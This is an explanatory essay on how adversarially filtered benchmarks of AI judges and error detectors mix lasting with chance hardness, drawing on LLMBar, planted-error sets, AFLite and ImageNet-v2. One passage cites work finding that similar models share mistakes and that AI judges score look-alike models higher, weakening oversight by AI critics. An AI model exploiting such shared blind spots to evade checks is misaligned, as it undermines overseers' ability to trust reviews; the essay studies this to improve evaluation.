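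The experts' agreement rate sets an upper limit on their average accuracy. On each pair where they disagreed, exactly one of them was right. If both were right on the other 57 pairs, their average accuracy was 97.5%, and each pair they both got wrong would lower it by 1.7 points. They probably made few such shared mistakes, because they were looking specifically for the answer that followed the instruction. Sampling error adds more uncertainty, since a 95% interval for the agreement rate runs from about 86% to 99%.

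### Whether ChatGPT's misses persisted

The flawed answers mostly fooled the judge. The published percentages imply that the June version of ChatGPT, with the plain prompt, chose the wrong answer in both orders on 165 of the 319 adversarial pairs and the right answer in both orders on 23. On the other 131, its choice depended on which answer came first. Counting every pair equally, 28% of its verdicts were correct. The table's 32.0% is higher because it gives the four kinds of pair equal weight.

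A score this far below 50% is hard to explain by luck. If ChatGPT had merely guessed on the surviving pairs and had an unlucky run of votes, it would have scored about 50% on a fresh run. It must have tended to pick the flawed answers.

However, the test used different prompts from the filter and ran at temperature zero, while the filtering judges had sampled their answers at temperature 1.0. The paper does not identify the version of ChatGPT that did the filtering. It also omits the average share of correct votes on the surviving pairs, which would be the starting point for measuring regression to the mean.

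It is also unclear how much difficulty the filter added. The researchers designed the flawed answers to be attractive, so ChatGPT might have preferred most of them without any filtering. Its accuracy on the natural pairs is not a valid baseline, because those pairs came from different sources. Separating the filter's effect from the design's would require testing ChatGPT on the unfiltered candidates.

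A smaller experiment in the same paper shows that such misses can depend on the model version and prompt. The researchers took instructions with a helpful and an unhelpful answer and added a request for an *unhelpful* response, which made the unhelpful answer correct. They again filtered the pairs against ChatGPT and inspected them by hand. With a prompt that listed the judging rules, the June version scored 20.3% and the March version 84.7%. When the prompt also required reasoning before the verdict, the June version scored 33.1% and the March version 29.7%. The March version's reasoning often ignored the request for unhelpfulness and supported the helpful answer. A designer who filtered with one of these combinations of version and prompt could get a set that was very hard for that combination but easy for the other version.

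GPT-4 had a similar weakness on sums in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. The researchers chose problems that GPT-4 solved correctly after seeing 16 worked examples but not after seeing four or fewer. When GPT-4 had to choose between a correct solution and one with undisclosed base-10 addition, it was right 21.3% of the time with the rules alone and 93.5% with the combined prompt.

### Why the difficulty did not carry over to the experts

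As with OpenAI's inserted bugs, nobody measured people's accuracy on the unfiltered items, but that matters less when people are nearly always right. If the experts were right on 97.5% of the filtered pairs, they could have done at most 2.5 points better on any other set. At the lower end of the interval for agreement, their accuracy on the filtered pairs would be at most about 93%, and if they rarely made the same mistake, it could be up to about seven points lower than on the unfiltered pairs.

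The difficulty extended to other models. LLaMA-2-70B was not used in the filtering but did about as badly as ChatGPT. GPT-4 did far better, but its accuracy was still 20 points lower on the adversarial pairs than on the natural ones. The experts had little trouble with the same pairs, but to a designer who tested only models, the difficulty would look like shared hardness.

The experts may have done better because they had a clearer task. Zeng and colleagues asked them which answer better followed the instruction, while the plain prompt asked models for the better answer in general. A model that chose a richer, more polished answer might have been answering a different question. When the researchers added rules that put following the instruction first, GPT-4's accuracy on the adversarial pairs rose from 73.1% to 80.8%, while ChatGPT's fell slightly, from 32.0% to 30.6%. An unclear question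 may therefore explain part of GPT-4's difficulty, but it does not explain ChatGPT's.

### What the inspection may have hidden

The researchers removed or rewrote pairs that had no objectively correct answer. This was sensible for a benchmark that needs reliable labels, but it also selected for pairs that people agree on, because any pair that left the researchers unsure would have been an obvious candidate for removal.

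Some such pairs have no right answer and do not belong in a test. Others have a right answer that is difficult to see, and removing them hides hardness that people and models share. The paper doesn't report how many pairs are of each kind.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 100 pairs remain after the ChatGPT filter, and people judge 60 of them with 98% accuracy and the other 40 with 60% accuracy, for an average of 83%. If the inspection removes 35 of the harder pairs, people's average on the rest rises to 95%, while ChatGPT's accuracy could stay the same.

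The natural pairs went through the same kind of inspection without the ChatGPT filter, so they give a rough check on whether inspection raises agreement. Many came from *AlpacaFarm*, whose human raters agreed with one another only 66% of the time. After the inspection, the experts agreed on 90% of the sampled natural pairs. The raters and the question they answered also differed, so the inspection may not explain the whole increase, but it could also have contributed to the high agreement on the adversarial pairs.

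Some debatable pairs remained after the inspection. One instruction is only "Make up a nickname for me." The answer labelled correct asks for an interesting fact about the person first, while the other offers the nickname "Nickname". That nickname is a poor reply, but it arguably follows the instruction. If a model chooses it, the error partly reflects a disagreement with the label.

The comparison on the remaining pairs still holds, because the models judged those same pairs and many of the models still failed. The result supports the narrow claim that LLMBar contains many flaws that fooled ChatGPT but that careful experts could see. It does not show that people would easily spot most of the flaws a ChatGPT filter retains.

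Ordinary raters might also do worse than the experts, who worked on the project and probably knew what kind of trick to expect. The human raters in *AlpacaFarm* preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and answers with lists 69% of the time. Those preferences may often have been reasonable, but in LLMBar the flawed answer is frequently the longer one. Zeng and colleagues also tested a reward model, a program trained on human preferences to score answers. It scored the correct answer higher in 70.0% of natural pairs but only 38.0% of adversarial ones. The program may have learned a cruder version of what its raters valued, so this result is only weak evidence of how those raters would have done.

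Designers cannot assume that a set meant to trouble models will be easy for people. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) compared human and model responses on several sets of adversarial questions and found that one of them, Bamboogle, was easier for models than for people. The task was answering questions, not finding flaws, but the comparison was possible only because people had answered the questions too.

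### Later results on the same pairs

*VERA* (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models as judges and tested them on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. After initial training on judging examples, the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters scored 56.1% and 55.0%. After further training that gave extra weight to selected mistakes, they scored 65.0% and 70.2%, still below the 73.1% that GPT-4 scored with the plain prompt in 2023. The pairs can therefore remain hard for newer models that were not used in the original filter. Both models are small, however, so their scores are not evidence of how the strongest current systems would do.

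*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) used LLMBar's adversarial pairs to check a new test of judges' robustness. Across thirteen models, error rates on LLMBar correlated strongly with results on the new test, so the pairs still separated better judges from worse ones. The paper calls the quality differences between LLMBar's answers coarse, which fits the high agreement among experts.

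Both studies scored models against the existing labels, so they don't measure how well people do. The human evidence described here comes from two readings of 80 pairs in 2023. Extending it to sets filtered by today's models would require new human ratings, because a stronger judge would catch many of the flaws that fooled ChatGPT, and the ones it missed might be harder for people too.

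## One hundred errors planted in psychology papers: repeated runs against different systems

Litvak ran language models more than once on the same 100 planted errors, and also ran different systems on them. The repeated runs reportedly found nothing new. The best single system caught 71 of the errors, while all the systems together caught 93.

The set has ten errors planted in each of ten open-access psychology papers, from statistical mistakes to unsupported causal claims. The published results cover nine configurations of general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and two paid review services, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. Some configurations differ only in how much the model reasons before answering. A language model judged whether each system's comments matched the planted errors.

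### An informal filter

The first version was too easy, and the models caught nearly every error. Litvak revised the errors over several rounds and found that making them harder to catch required deleting text as well as altering it. One deletion removed a statistical transformation that a meta-analysis needs, and another removed the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure.

These revisions were an informal filter. Xi and colleagues discarded each error that a model caught in a recorded search, but Litvak describes no such rule for individual errors. *SciReview* is a benchmark of conceptual errors that experts insert into research texts. It filters the errors more formally, using several leading models to sort them into baseline and challenging tiers.

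Switching to a harder kind of error creates lasting difficulty, as rewriting did for OpenAI's inserted bugs. Keeping errors because a model happened to miss them would add some regression to the mean. The paper does not show how much of each occurred or name the models used in the revisions. If the revisions targeted older models, newer ones should have an advantage, but the results are mixed. GPT-5.5 caught more errors than GPT-5.4, but Claude Opus 4.8 caught fewer than the older Opus 4.6 (52 versus 59).

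### Three reruns of the same models

With high reasoning, GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors and missed 29. If every error had a 71% chance of being caught in each run, three more runs would have found about 28 of those 29. Litvak reran the general-purpose models three times and reports that the reruns found no additional errors. This suggests that a model tends to miss the same errors each time it reads a paper, rather than missing them by chance.

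The result is surprisingly clean, though. Zhou and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.74 between repeated runs on programming problems. With that correlation and the Beta distribution described earlier, three reruns should recover about nine of the 29 errors. Even at 0.95, the highest correlation they found, the reruns should recover about two. The nine general-purpose configurations had 398 misses in total, so three reruns of each would have given almost 1,200 chances to catch an error that the configuration had missed. Son and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 caught twice as many natural errors in at least one of four runs as in a single run.

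Litvak gives the reruns only a few sentences and no counts. If the comparison was between total scores, newly caught errors could have gone unnoticed because they were offset by errors that were no longer caught. These models may also really have been more consistent. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning made about 51 comments per paper, so it had less need to leave out problems it found than a model limited to a few comments.

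The reruns also did not vary the settings, and Litvak suggests changing the temperature in future work. A model can repeatedly miss an error under one set of instructions but catch it under another. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* compared a one-sentence request for a referee report with a long set of checking instructions. On machine-learning papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 20 of 180 planted errors with the short request and 92 with the long instructions. A filter that used the short request would have kept 160 errors, of which the same model caught at least 72 with the long instructions.

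Random mistakes by the automated judge are unlikely to explain the absence of new catches, because they would tend to produce a few false catches on each rerun. But a judge that rejected the same correct comment every time could hide real catches. Litvak replaced early matching methods that were too simple, but checked only some of the final matches. The planted errors were also only spot-checked.

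### If one system had been the filter

None of the eleven configurations was a reference detector for the set, but the published counts show what would have happened if one had been.

| Filter | Errors left | Caught by at least one other system | Caught by GPT-5.5 with high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 29 | 22 (76%) | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41 | 34 (83%) | At least 12 (29%) |
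| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58 | 51 (88%) | At least 29 (50%) |
| Reviewer3 | 70 | 63 (90%) | At least 41 (59%) |

The last column follows from subtraction. Reviewer3 caught 30 errors and GPT-5.5 caught 71, so even if GPT-5.5 found all 30 of Reviewer3's, it found at least 41 that Reviewer3 missed. Filtering with Reviewer3 would therefore leave 70 "hard" errors, but one other system, GPT-5.5, caught most of them.

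Some of that difference comes from how much each system writes. Reviewer3 made about 12 comments per paper, a quarter as many as GPT-5.5. An error that it detected but left out of a short review would look the same as one it failed to detect.

If the reruns are reliable, the 22 errors in the first row show detector-specific hardness, because GPT-5.5 with high reasoning kept missing them while other systems caught them. One of those systems was GPT-5.5 without reasoning, which caught 66 errors in all, so some of the 22 may have been hard only for one setting of the model. Few of the 22 needed a review service to catch them, since the general-purpose models together caught 91 errors and the two review services added only two more.

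The seven errors that nobody caught point to shared hardness. If all 100 errors were equally catchable and the systems' results were independent, the chance that all eleven would miss a given error would be the product of their miss rates:

0.29 × 0.34 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.41 × 0.43 × 0.44 × 0.48 × 0.58 × 0.64 × 0.70 ≈ 0.00015

That predicts about 0.015 uncaught errors in a set of 100. The actual number was seven, more than 400 times as many, so some errors must be much harder than others for all these systems. The discrepancy may be slightly larger, because the paper lists 14 configurations as run and does not specify whether the pooled total of 93 includes errors caught by the three missing from its table.

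### Why pooling makes the survivors look easy

Together, the other systems caught 76% of the errors that GPT-5.5 missed. This figure counts an error as caught if any of ten attempts by different detectors succeeded, so a typical system could have caught far fewer.

Over the full 100 errors, the other ten configurations caught 52 each on average. Two invented cases show how differently they could have done on the 29 survivors while still catching 22 between them:

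- If seven errors were impossible for every system and the other 93 were equally catchable, each of the ten would catch about 12 of the 29 on average, or 42%.
- If all 29 were equally hard for the other systems, each would need to catch only about four of them, or 13%.

In both cases the systems' results are otherwise independent. Filtering on GPT-5.5 would lower the other systems' average catch rate by about 10 points in the first case and 39 in the second. If GPT-5.5's own 71-point drop were entirely real, about 13% of it would carry over to the others in the first case and 54% in the second. The pooled total can't distinguish these cases, but the individual results could, and Litvak has made the outputs public.

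Pooling also produces more comments, which gives the judge more chances to match one to a planted error by mistake. The ten other configurations together made about 313 comments per paper. If the judge wrongly credited each system with 2% of the errors it had missed, independently for each system, an error that all ten had missed would have an 18% chance of counting as caught. Litvak did not measure how many comments were wrong, so a pool that catches 93 errors may also contain many false alarms.

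### The seven omissions

The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. One of them removed a paper's statements about preregistration (recording a study's plan in advance) and its assurance that all measures and exclusions were reported. Without these, readers cannot rule out that the researchers reported only the analyses that gave the results they wanted.

The paper does not report how many of the 100 errors were omissions, so it is unclear how surprising it is that all seven uncaught errors were omissions. If omissions were no harder to catch than other errors, the chance of this happening would be under 1% if half of the 100 errors were omissions, and about 20% if 80% were.

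Other evidence suggests that omissions are indeed unusually hard for language models to detect. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested models that compare a clinical note with the transcript of the consultation. They made pairs of notes, one intact and one with a single error, and measured how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. Across eight judge designs based on one model, the rate was 79 to 94% when the error was an addition or alteration, and 50 to 63% when it was an omission.

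Asking eight times instead of once improved the results on omissions by only one to five points. The gap remained with a model from the Gemini family, which scored 95 to 96% on additions and alterations and 55 to 68% on omissions. The weakness persisted through both repetition and a change of model, as a shared blind spot would, and it fits Litvak's seven errors.

Fox and colleagues attribute the problem to the question "is anything missing?", which gives a model no passage to examine. Models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. One version of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the intact ones. The models still missed most omissions, but the improvement shows that some of the difficulty came from how the task was set up.

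A reviewer of a psychology paper has no transcript to work from, but a system given a list of what such papers should disclose might catch some of the seven errors. Litvak did not try this, so the results show only that the errors are hard for the eleven configurations under the instructions they received. They may not be hard for every AI system.

No one gave the papers to human reviewers either, so it is unknown whether people share the difficulty. Litvak expects a careful reviewer to notice the missing information. In a study by Biro and colleagues that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but only a quarter to a third of each.

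Some of the seven may be invalid items. Many sound papers never had a preregistration statement, so the lack of one does not prove that anything is wrong. Whether a reviewer should have raised the omission depends on the standards of the field and what else the paper discloses.

### A larger set without a difficulty filter

For *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen and colleagues planted 3,365 errors in 74 papers from eight fields. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the errors, and a program removed edits that were duplicates or broke the document. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then applied a checklist to each remaining edit. It rejected edits that looked like typos and edits that nothing in the paper or the altered passage showed to be wrong. Claude saw the original and altered passages side by side, and the researchers did not select errors for having been missed by a reviewer. The screening should therefore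 cause no regression to the mean, and it should remove many errors that a reader could not detect.

On the 24 papers that every model reviewed, GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of the errors with a single request and 71.6% as part of OpenAIReview, a system that checks a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary. OpenAIReview did much better on false claims and errors in experimental design. Small edits to equations were hard for GPT-5.5 under both procedures, with catch rates of 45.8% for the single request and 47.3% for OpenAIReview.

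Six models running in OpenAIReview together caught 83.3% of the errors. The five models other than GPT-5.5 therefore caught about 41% of the errors it missed. This is well below the 76% in Litvak's set, but that pool had ten other configurations instead of five, and four of the five here were smaller, cheaper models. If the errors had been equally easy to catch and the six models independent, all six would have missed only 0.7% of them, but they missed 16.7%. These were mostly alterations and false statements, so missing text is not the only kind of error that is hard for several models to catch.

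Invalid items could account for many of the errors that no model caught. One of the researchers checked 40 errors by hand and judged 33 valid, two not to be errors and five ambiguous. The seven doubtful ones are 17.5% of the sample, close to the share that no model caught. That may be a coincidence, because the check did not compare the doubtful errors with the uncaught ones.

Nguyen and colleagues report no repeated runs of the same model, so GPT-5.5 might have caught some of the other models' extra finds on a second attempt. The results for the mathematics papers are uncertain for the same reason. A single request to GPT-5.5 found 23 of the 29 errors (79.3%), while OpenAIReview found 18 (62.1%) using the same model. The single request therefore found at least five of the 11 errors that OpenAIReview missed. Repeating each procedure would show whether the difference came from the way OpenAIReview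 divides up a paper or from luck.

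## Eighteen filter models compared, and later evidence on shared mistakes

Suppose a designer filters a set of planted errors with one model, and a second model does badly on the errors that remain. The second model may be weak, the remaining errors may be hard for every model, or the two models may miss the same kinds of errors. The designer can't tell which from a single filter, but can by testing several models against several filters. A filter that leaves generally hard errors lowers every model's score, and a weak model scores badly with every filter. Detector-specific hardness appears as an extra drop when the filter and the tested model are the same.

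FLAWS has only two filter models, and each filtered errors it had written itself. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) had earlier used 18 models as filters and tested the same 18 on the filtered sets. Its items were questions about language rather than planted errors, and its models were small by current standards (45 million to 1.5 billion parameters). The study is therefore only an analogy, in which a correct answer corresponds to a caught error.

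### How AFLite filters questions

The researchers used four datasets. Each example in MNLI and SNLI is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The filtering method was AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering), which first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019).

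AFLite first trains the filter model on a small part of the training data and uses it to turn each question into a list of numbers. Then 64 simple classifiers, each trained on a different random sample of questions, predict the answers from those numbers. AFLite removes every question that at least 75% of the classifiers answer correctly. It repeats this with new classifiers until few questions are easy enough to remove.

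A question stays only if at least 17 of the 64 classifiers get it wrong, so questions rarely stay by chance. If each classifier has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly, a filter with one classifier would keep that question 10% of the time, while a round of AFLite with 64 independent classifiers would keep it about once in 7,000 attempts. In practice the classifiers all use the same numbers, so a quirk in the filter model's initial training could cause many of them to err at once. Phang and colleagues therefore repeated that training on three random samples and averaged the results.

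*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) compared AFLite with a simpler filter that used one model and one pass. The language model RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the SNLI questions that the simpler filter kept and 62.6% on an AFLite set of the same size. The simpler filter probably kept more questions by chance, but its lack of repeated rounds may also have contributed to the gap.

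### Lower scores and unstable rankings

Phang and colleagues trained the tested models separately from the filters, so a tested model's own luck did not affect which questions were chosen. On the full MNLI validation set, the models scored between 60.2% and 90.8%. After filtering with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Stronger filters generally produced lower scores on all four datasets, although most models stayed well above chance on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. Much of the hardness therefore carried over from the filter to the other models.

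A few of the weakest models did slightly better as the filters became stronger. The researchers suggest that these models rely on crude rules of thumb. A weak filter removes the questions on which those rules work and keeps the ones on which they fail. A strong filter also removes many of the questions on which the rules fail, because it can answer them.

The ranking of the models also changed from one filter to another, especially on MNLI and SNLI. This could mean that filtered sets are unreliable for comparing models. Phang and colleagues suggest instead that a strong filter leaves mostly questions on which every model is close to guessing. On MNLI the scores then fall between about 35% and 45%, so a few lucky answers can move a model several places. If they are right, much of the instability is noise, and a larger set of questions would reduce it.

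### The penalty for sharing the filter's base

A pretrained base is the general-purpose network that developers later train for a particular task. When the filter and the tested model had the same base, the tested model usually fell several places in the ranking. The weakest models could not fall further, and no model rose. Noise alone would have moved some weak models up as well as strong ones down, so it does not explain this pattern. The penalty persisted after fresh training on the task, which suggests that it came from the base.

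Phang and colleagues report this penalty in ranks. A smaller grid by Le Bras and colleagues shows it in percentage points on SNLI:

| Tested | Unfiltered | ESIM as filter | BERT as filter | RoBERTa as filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.7% | 61.5% | 54.2% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| People | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |

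Changing the filter from ESIM to BERT lowered BERT's score by 12.9 points and the other two models' scores by about 7.4. Changing it from BERT to RoBERTa lowered RoBERTa's score by 8.8 points, BERT's by 4.8 and ESIM's by 2.3. Each time, the model that matched the new filter lost at least four points more than the others. This extra loss is small compared with the total drops, which ranged from 14 to 37 points. The models in this experiment also trained on filtered questions, which may have added to the drops.

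Phang and colleagues also tested models on questions that people had written to fool a particular model, much as OpenAI's contractors wrote bugs against a critic. Two rounds of the ANLI dataset targeted RoBERTa-large. Most models did no better than guessing on them, but a newly trained RoBERTa-large did markedly worse. The researchers drew no strong conclusion because there were so few datasets of this kind.

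### Questions on which people disagreed

Unlike the planted-error sets, the SNLI grid includes human scores on both the filtered and the unfiltered questions. Filtering with RoBERTa lowered RoBERTa's score by 30.0 points and people's by 10.3, about a third as much.

Some of that third may not be shared hardness. The human scores come from the five people who originally labelled each question, and their majority label set the correct answer, so a lower human score means that more labellers disagreed with the majority. Phang and colleagues found the same pattern on MNLI, where average agreement fell from 88.5% on the full set to 73.2% after filtering with the strongest model. The lowest possible figure was 60%, because the dataset included a question only if at least three of the five labellers agreed. Questions that AFLite removed in its first round had agreement of about 91%.

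The researchers could not tell whether the low-agreement questions were difficult, ambiguous or wrongly labelled. They suggest combining several filter models to reduce the penalty on any one of them. However, they expect this would still leave too many disputed questions, because every strong filter kept them.

### Whether stronger models share more mistakes

No comparable grid appears to exist for current models looking for planted errors. Studies of whether models make the same mistakes offer indirect evidence.

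In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on HELM (71 models) and 42% of the time on HuggingFace (349 models). Choosing among the wrong answers at random would have produced 33% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, accuracy one standard deviation above average for both models was associated with 13.5 points more agreement, compared with only 2.2 points for sharing a company. On HuggingFace, the increases were 5.0 points for accuracy, 6.6 for a shared company and 7.6 for a shared architecture.

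Random choice is a weak baseline for shared mistakes, because some wrong answers are likely to be chosen by any model. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter one by estimating from other models how likely each question's wrong answers were to be chosen. They asked 38 models every question five times across ten benchmarks. On a scale where zero is chance and one is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.17 among pairs whose writing had the most similar patterns and 0.09, still above chance, among the least similar pairs.

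Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that stronger models' mistakes are more alike. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected from accuracy alone. In another experiment, nine models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A critic may therefore be more likely to miss an error if a similar model wrote it.

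Wrong answer keys could explain some of this trend, because they cause a larger share of the apparent mistakes when models are more accurate. Both 2025 studies are also observational and rely mainly on multiple-choice questions, so they do not show how often two critics would miss the same flaw in a long document.

### What correlated misses imply for a filter

Carry-over depends on whether two models miss the same items, even if their wrong answers differ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models on 1,000 MNLI questions, each labeled by 100 people. The models disagreed with the majority label on about 32% of questions, and the correlation between two models' misses averaged 0.39. If one such model were used as a filter, a second with the same error rate would correctly answer about 41% of the questions the first missed, compared with 68% of the full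 set.

For two detectors with equal catch rates, the carry-over equals the correlation between their misses divided by the correlation between repeated runs of the filter. Kohli's study does not give the correlation between repeated runs. If it were between 0.74 and 0.95, as it was for many of the models that Zhou and colleagues tested on programming problems, between 41% and 53% of the lasting hardness would carry over. Disputed labels probably inflate that estimate. On the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, Kohli's results imply an average correlation between misses of about 0.30, instead of 0.39.

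Using a model from another company as the second detector may not help much. In Kohli's panel, same-company pairs had a correlation only 0.05 higher than other pairs, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also found no clear difference between same-family and other pairs when 15 small models estimated quantities. But *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data, found correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. These results do not contradict the penalty that Phang and colleagues found, because two models from one company can have different pretrained bases.

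Some recent models share far fewer mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on checking whether AI agents' work met a list of requirements. Their sets of mistakes overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Whether that is more than chance depends on how often the models err. The mistakes of two models that err independently would overlap by about 5% if each model erred on 10% of items, and by about 18% if each erred on 30%.

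### Two models on the same planted errors

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides a more direct comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts and inserted five errors into each. Claude and models from other companies then reviewed them, with three runs per condition.

In one run, Claude caught 56 of the 150 errors. Using that run as a filter would have left 94 errors. A second Claude review caught eight of those 94 (9%), while GPT-5.4 caught 29 (31%). GPT-5.4 caught 64 of the full 150 (43%), so the errors Claude missed were also harder than average for GPT-5.4, but it could still catch many of them.

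The 9% does not come from a clean retest. Claude's other two runs caught only 37 and 29 errors in total, so the second review found fewer errors across the whole set. An automated matcher also scored the catches, and nobody checked its results by hand. The matcher relied partly on Korean keywords, although many of the reviews in Claude's first run were in English.

Across all the runs, two reviews by the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, and reviews by Claude and another company's model shared 37% to 46%. GPT-5.4's greater ability may explain some of what it added. Of the 145 errors for which Song could make the comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews caught 76, nearly as many as the 82 caught by one review from each model.

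## Measuring how much of the hardness is real

No one appears to have measured and corrected for the luck in a filtered error set, but Engstrom and colleagues did both for a set of photographs called ImageNet-v2. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built that set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) as a new test for image-recognition models. They followed the process behind ImageNet, the standard collection, as closely as they could, but models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images.

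Recht and colleagues had tried to rule out the possibility that the new images were simply harder to recognise. They showed each candidate photograph from Flickr to about ten paid annotators and recorded its selection frequency, the share who agreed that it matched its label. They chose candidates whose selection frequencies matched those of the original images in the same category. If 40% of the original goldfish pictures scored between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures came from that range.

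By those votes, the new set looked slightly easier, with an average selection frequency of 73% against 71% for the original. Engstrom and colleagues then showed images from both sets to 40 new annotators per image. The original set now averaged 85.2% and the new one 80.7%, which put the new set 4.5 points below the original instead of two points above it.

### What noisy matching did to ImageNet-v2

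ImageNet's creators had already discarded many confusing pictures, but nobody had done so for the Flickr candidates. A candidate with a high score was therefore more likely than an original image with the same score to be a mediocre picture with lucky votes, and matching on the votes let such pictures in. Recht and colleagues selected images that looked easy, and these turned out harder on a second measurement. An error filter selects in the opposite direction, so the errors it keeps turn out easier than they first looked.

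Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simple model. Suppose the true selection frequencies of the candidates follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, those of the original images follow one with α + 1 and β, and the designer matches them using n votes per image. The chance of accepting a candidate with true frequency s is then proportional to α + ns. The ns part favours recognisable images in just the right proportion, while the constant α accepts candidates regardless of quality. The matched set is therefore a mixture:

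- a share n/(n + α + β) has the distribution of the original images;
- the remaining (α + β)/(n + α + β) has the distribution of the unselected candidates.

If α and β are both 2, ten votes per image give a set that is 71% like the originals and 29% like the candidates. With forty votes, the set is 91% like the originals. This percentage follows the same formula as the real share of the hardness after k straight misses, with the number of votes in place of the number of filter runs.

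The model is only an illustration, so the researchers used the new votes to estimate how much of the accuracy gap came from the mismatch. The gap averaged 11.7 points across models. Reweighting the new images to match the originals on the 40 votes reduced it to 5.7 points, but 40 votes are still somewhat noisy. The jackknife, a standard correction that estimates bias from how the result changes when one annotator is left out, reduced it to 4.6 points. Fitting a statistical model of the true selection frequencies reduced it to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. By the last estimate, noisy matching accounts for about 70% of the original gap.

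The remeasurement also shows why a retest needs a control group. The average for the original images rose from 71% to 85% even though the images had not changed, probably because the second experiment paid annotators more and screened them. If the researchers had remeasured only the new images, they would have seen a rise from 73% to 81% and might have concluded that the images were easier than previously thought. They also checked the effect without changing annotators, by matching on five of the original votes per image and setting the rest aside. The votes used for matching overstated the average selection frequency by two to three points.

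Recht and colleagues do not appear to have published a full reply. All four co-wrote *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), which provides relevant evidence but does not discuss the correction. Five trained people, all co-authors of the paper, labelled 1,000 images from each set. Each person's accuracy differed by less than one point between the sets, while the models' accuracy fell by five to eight points on the new set, even when the scoring accepted every reasonable label. The new images may therefore be less recognisable to paid annotators without being noticeably harder for trained people. With 1,000 images per set, though, the comparison could miss a difference of a point or two.

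### Two runs before filtering

Designers of error sets can do better than a later correction by measuring the noise before they discard anything. They run the reference detector twice on the whole pool under identical conditions. If the runs are independent given the error, the chance of catching an error both times is d², so

Var(d) ≈ share of errors caught twice − (average catch rate)²

In the invented pool of 100 errors, the detector would catch about 43 twice, 31 once and 27 not at all. Its average catch rate is 58%, so the estimate is 0.426 − 0.336 = 0.09. Dividing that by m(1 − m) gives a real share of 37%, as before.

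The same counts give the retest rate directly. If the designer filtered on either run and used the other as the retest, the average result over the two choices would be

retest rate = caught once / (caught once + 2 × missed twice)

which is 31/(31 + 54), or about 37% with unrounded counts.

With a pool of 100 errors, the 95% interval for the share of the hardness that is real would run from about 18% to 55%. With 400 errors, it would narrow to 28% to 46%. Two runs are enough to estimate the variance, so a designer with money left over usually gains more by testing more errors than by adding a third run.

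The designer must publish a score from a run that played no part in the filtering. If the designer uses the first run to choose which errors to keep, a second run gives a fair score on them. If the designer then uses the second run to discard more errors, a third is needed. A designer who has only the survivors can still retest them and calculate the real share of the hardness as 1 − (retest rate)/m, provided that m, the catch rate on the full pool, was measured under the same conditions.

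### Repeating the filter's conditions

The first retest should use the same model version, instructions, settings, file format, number of permitted answers and scoring rule as the filter run. *FLAWS* changed several of these after its single filter run, so nobody can tell how much of the recovery in its final test came from chance.

Model versions and caching are easy to overlook. A request may name a model by an alias that the provider can later point to a different version, and a cache may return the first answer again when a judgement is repeated. The stability check in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) accounted for both. It logged the version behind every response and interleaved five passes over the same material, so that a change over time would not look like a difference between items. It also bypassed the cache when repeating a language model's judgements.

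The retest should include a random sample of the discarded errors. If the detector now catches more of both the kept and the discarded errors, it has probably changed or the scoring has become more lenient. If it catches more of the kept errors and fewer of the discarded ones, the change fits regression to the mean.

The designer can then change one condition at a time and retest both groups. If new instructions raise the catch rate by ten points on both survivors and discarded errors, the instructions are better in general. If the gain is much larger on the survivors, many of the misses depended on the old wording.

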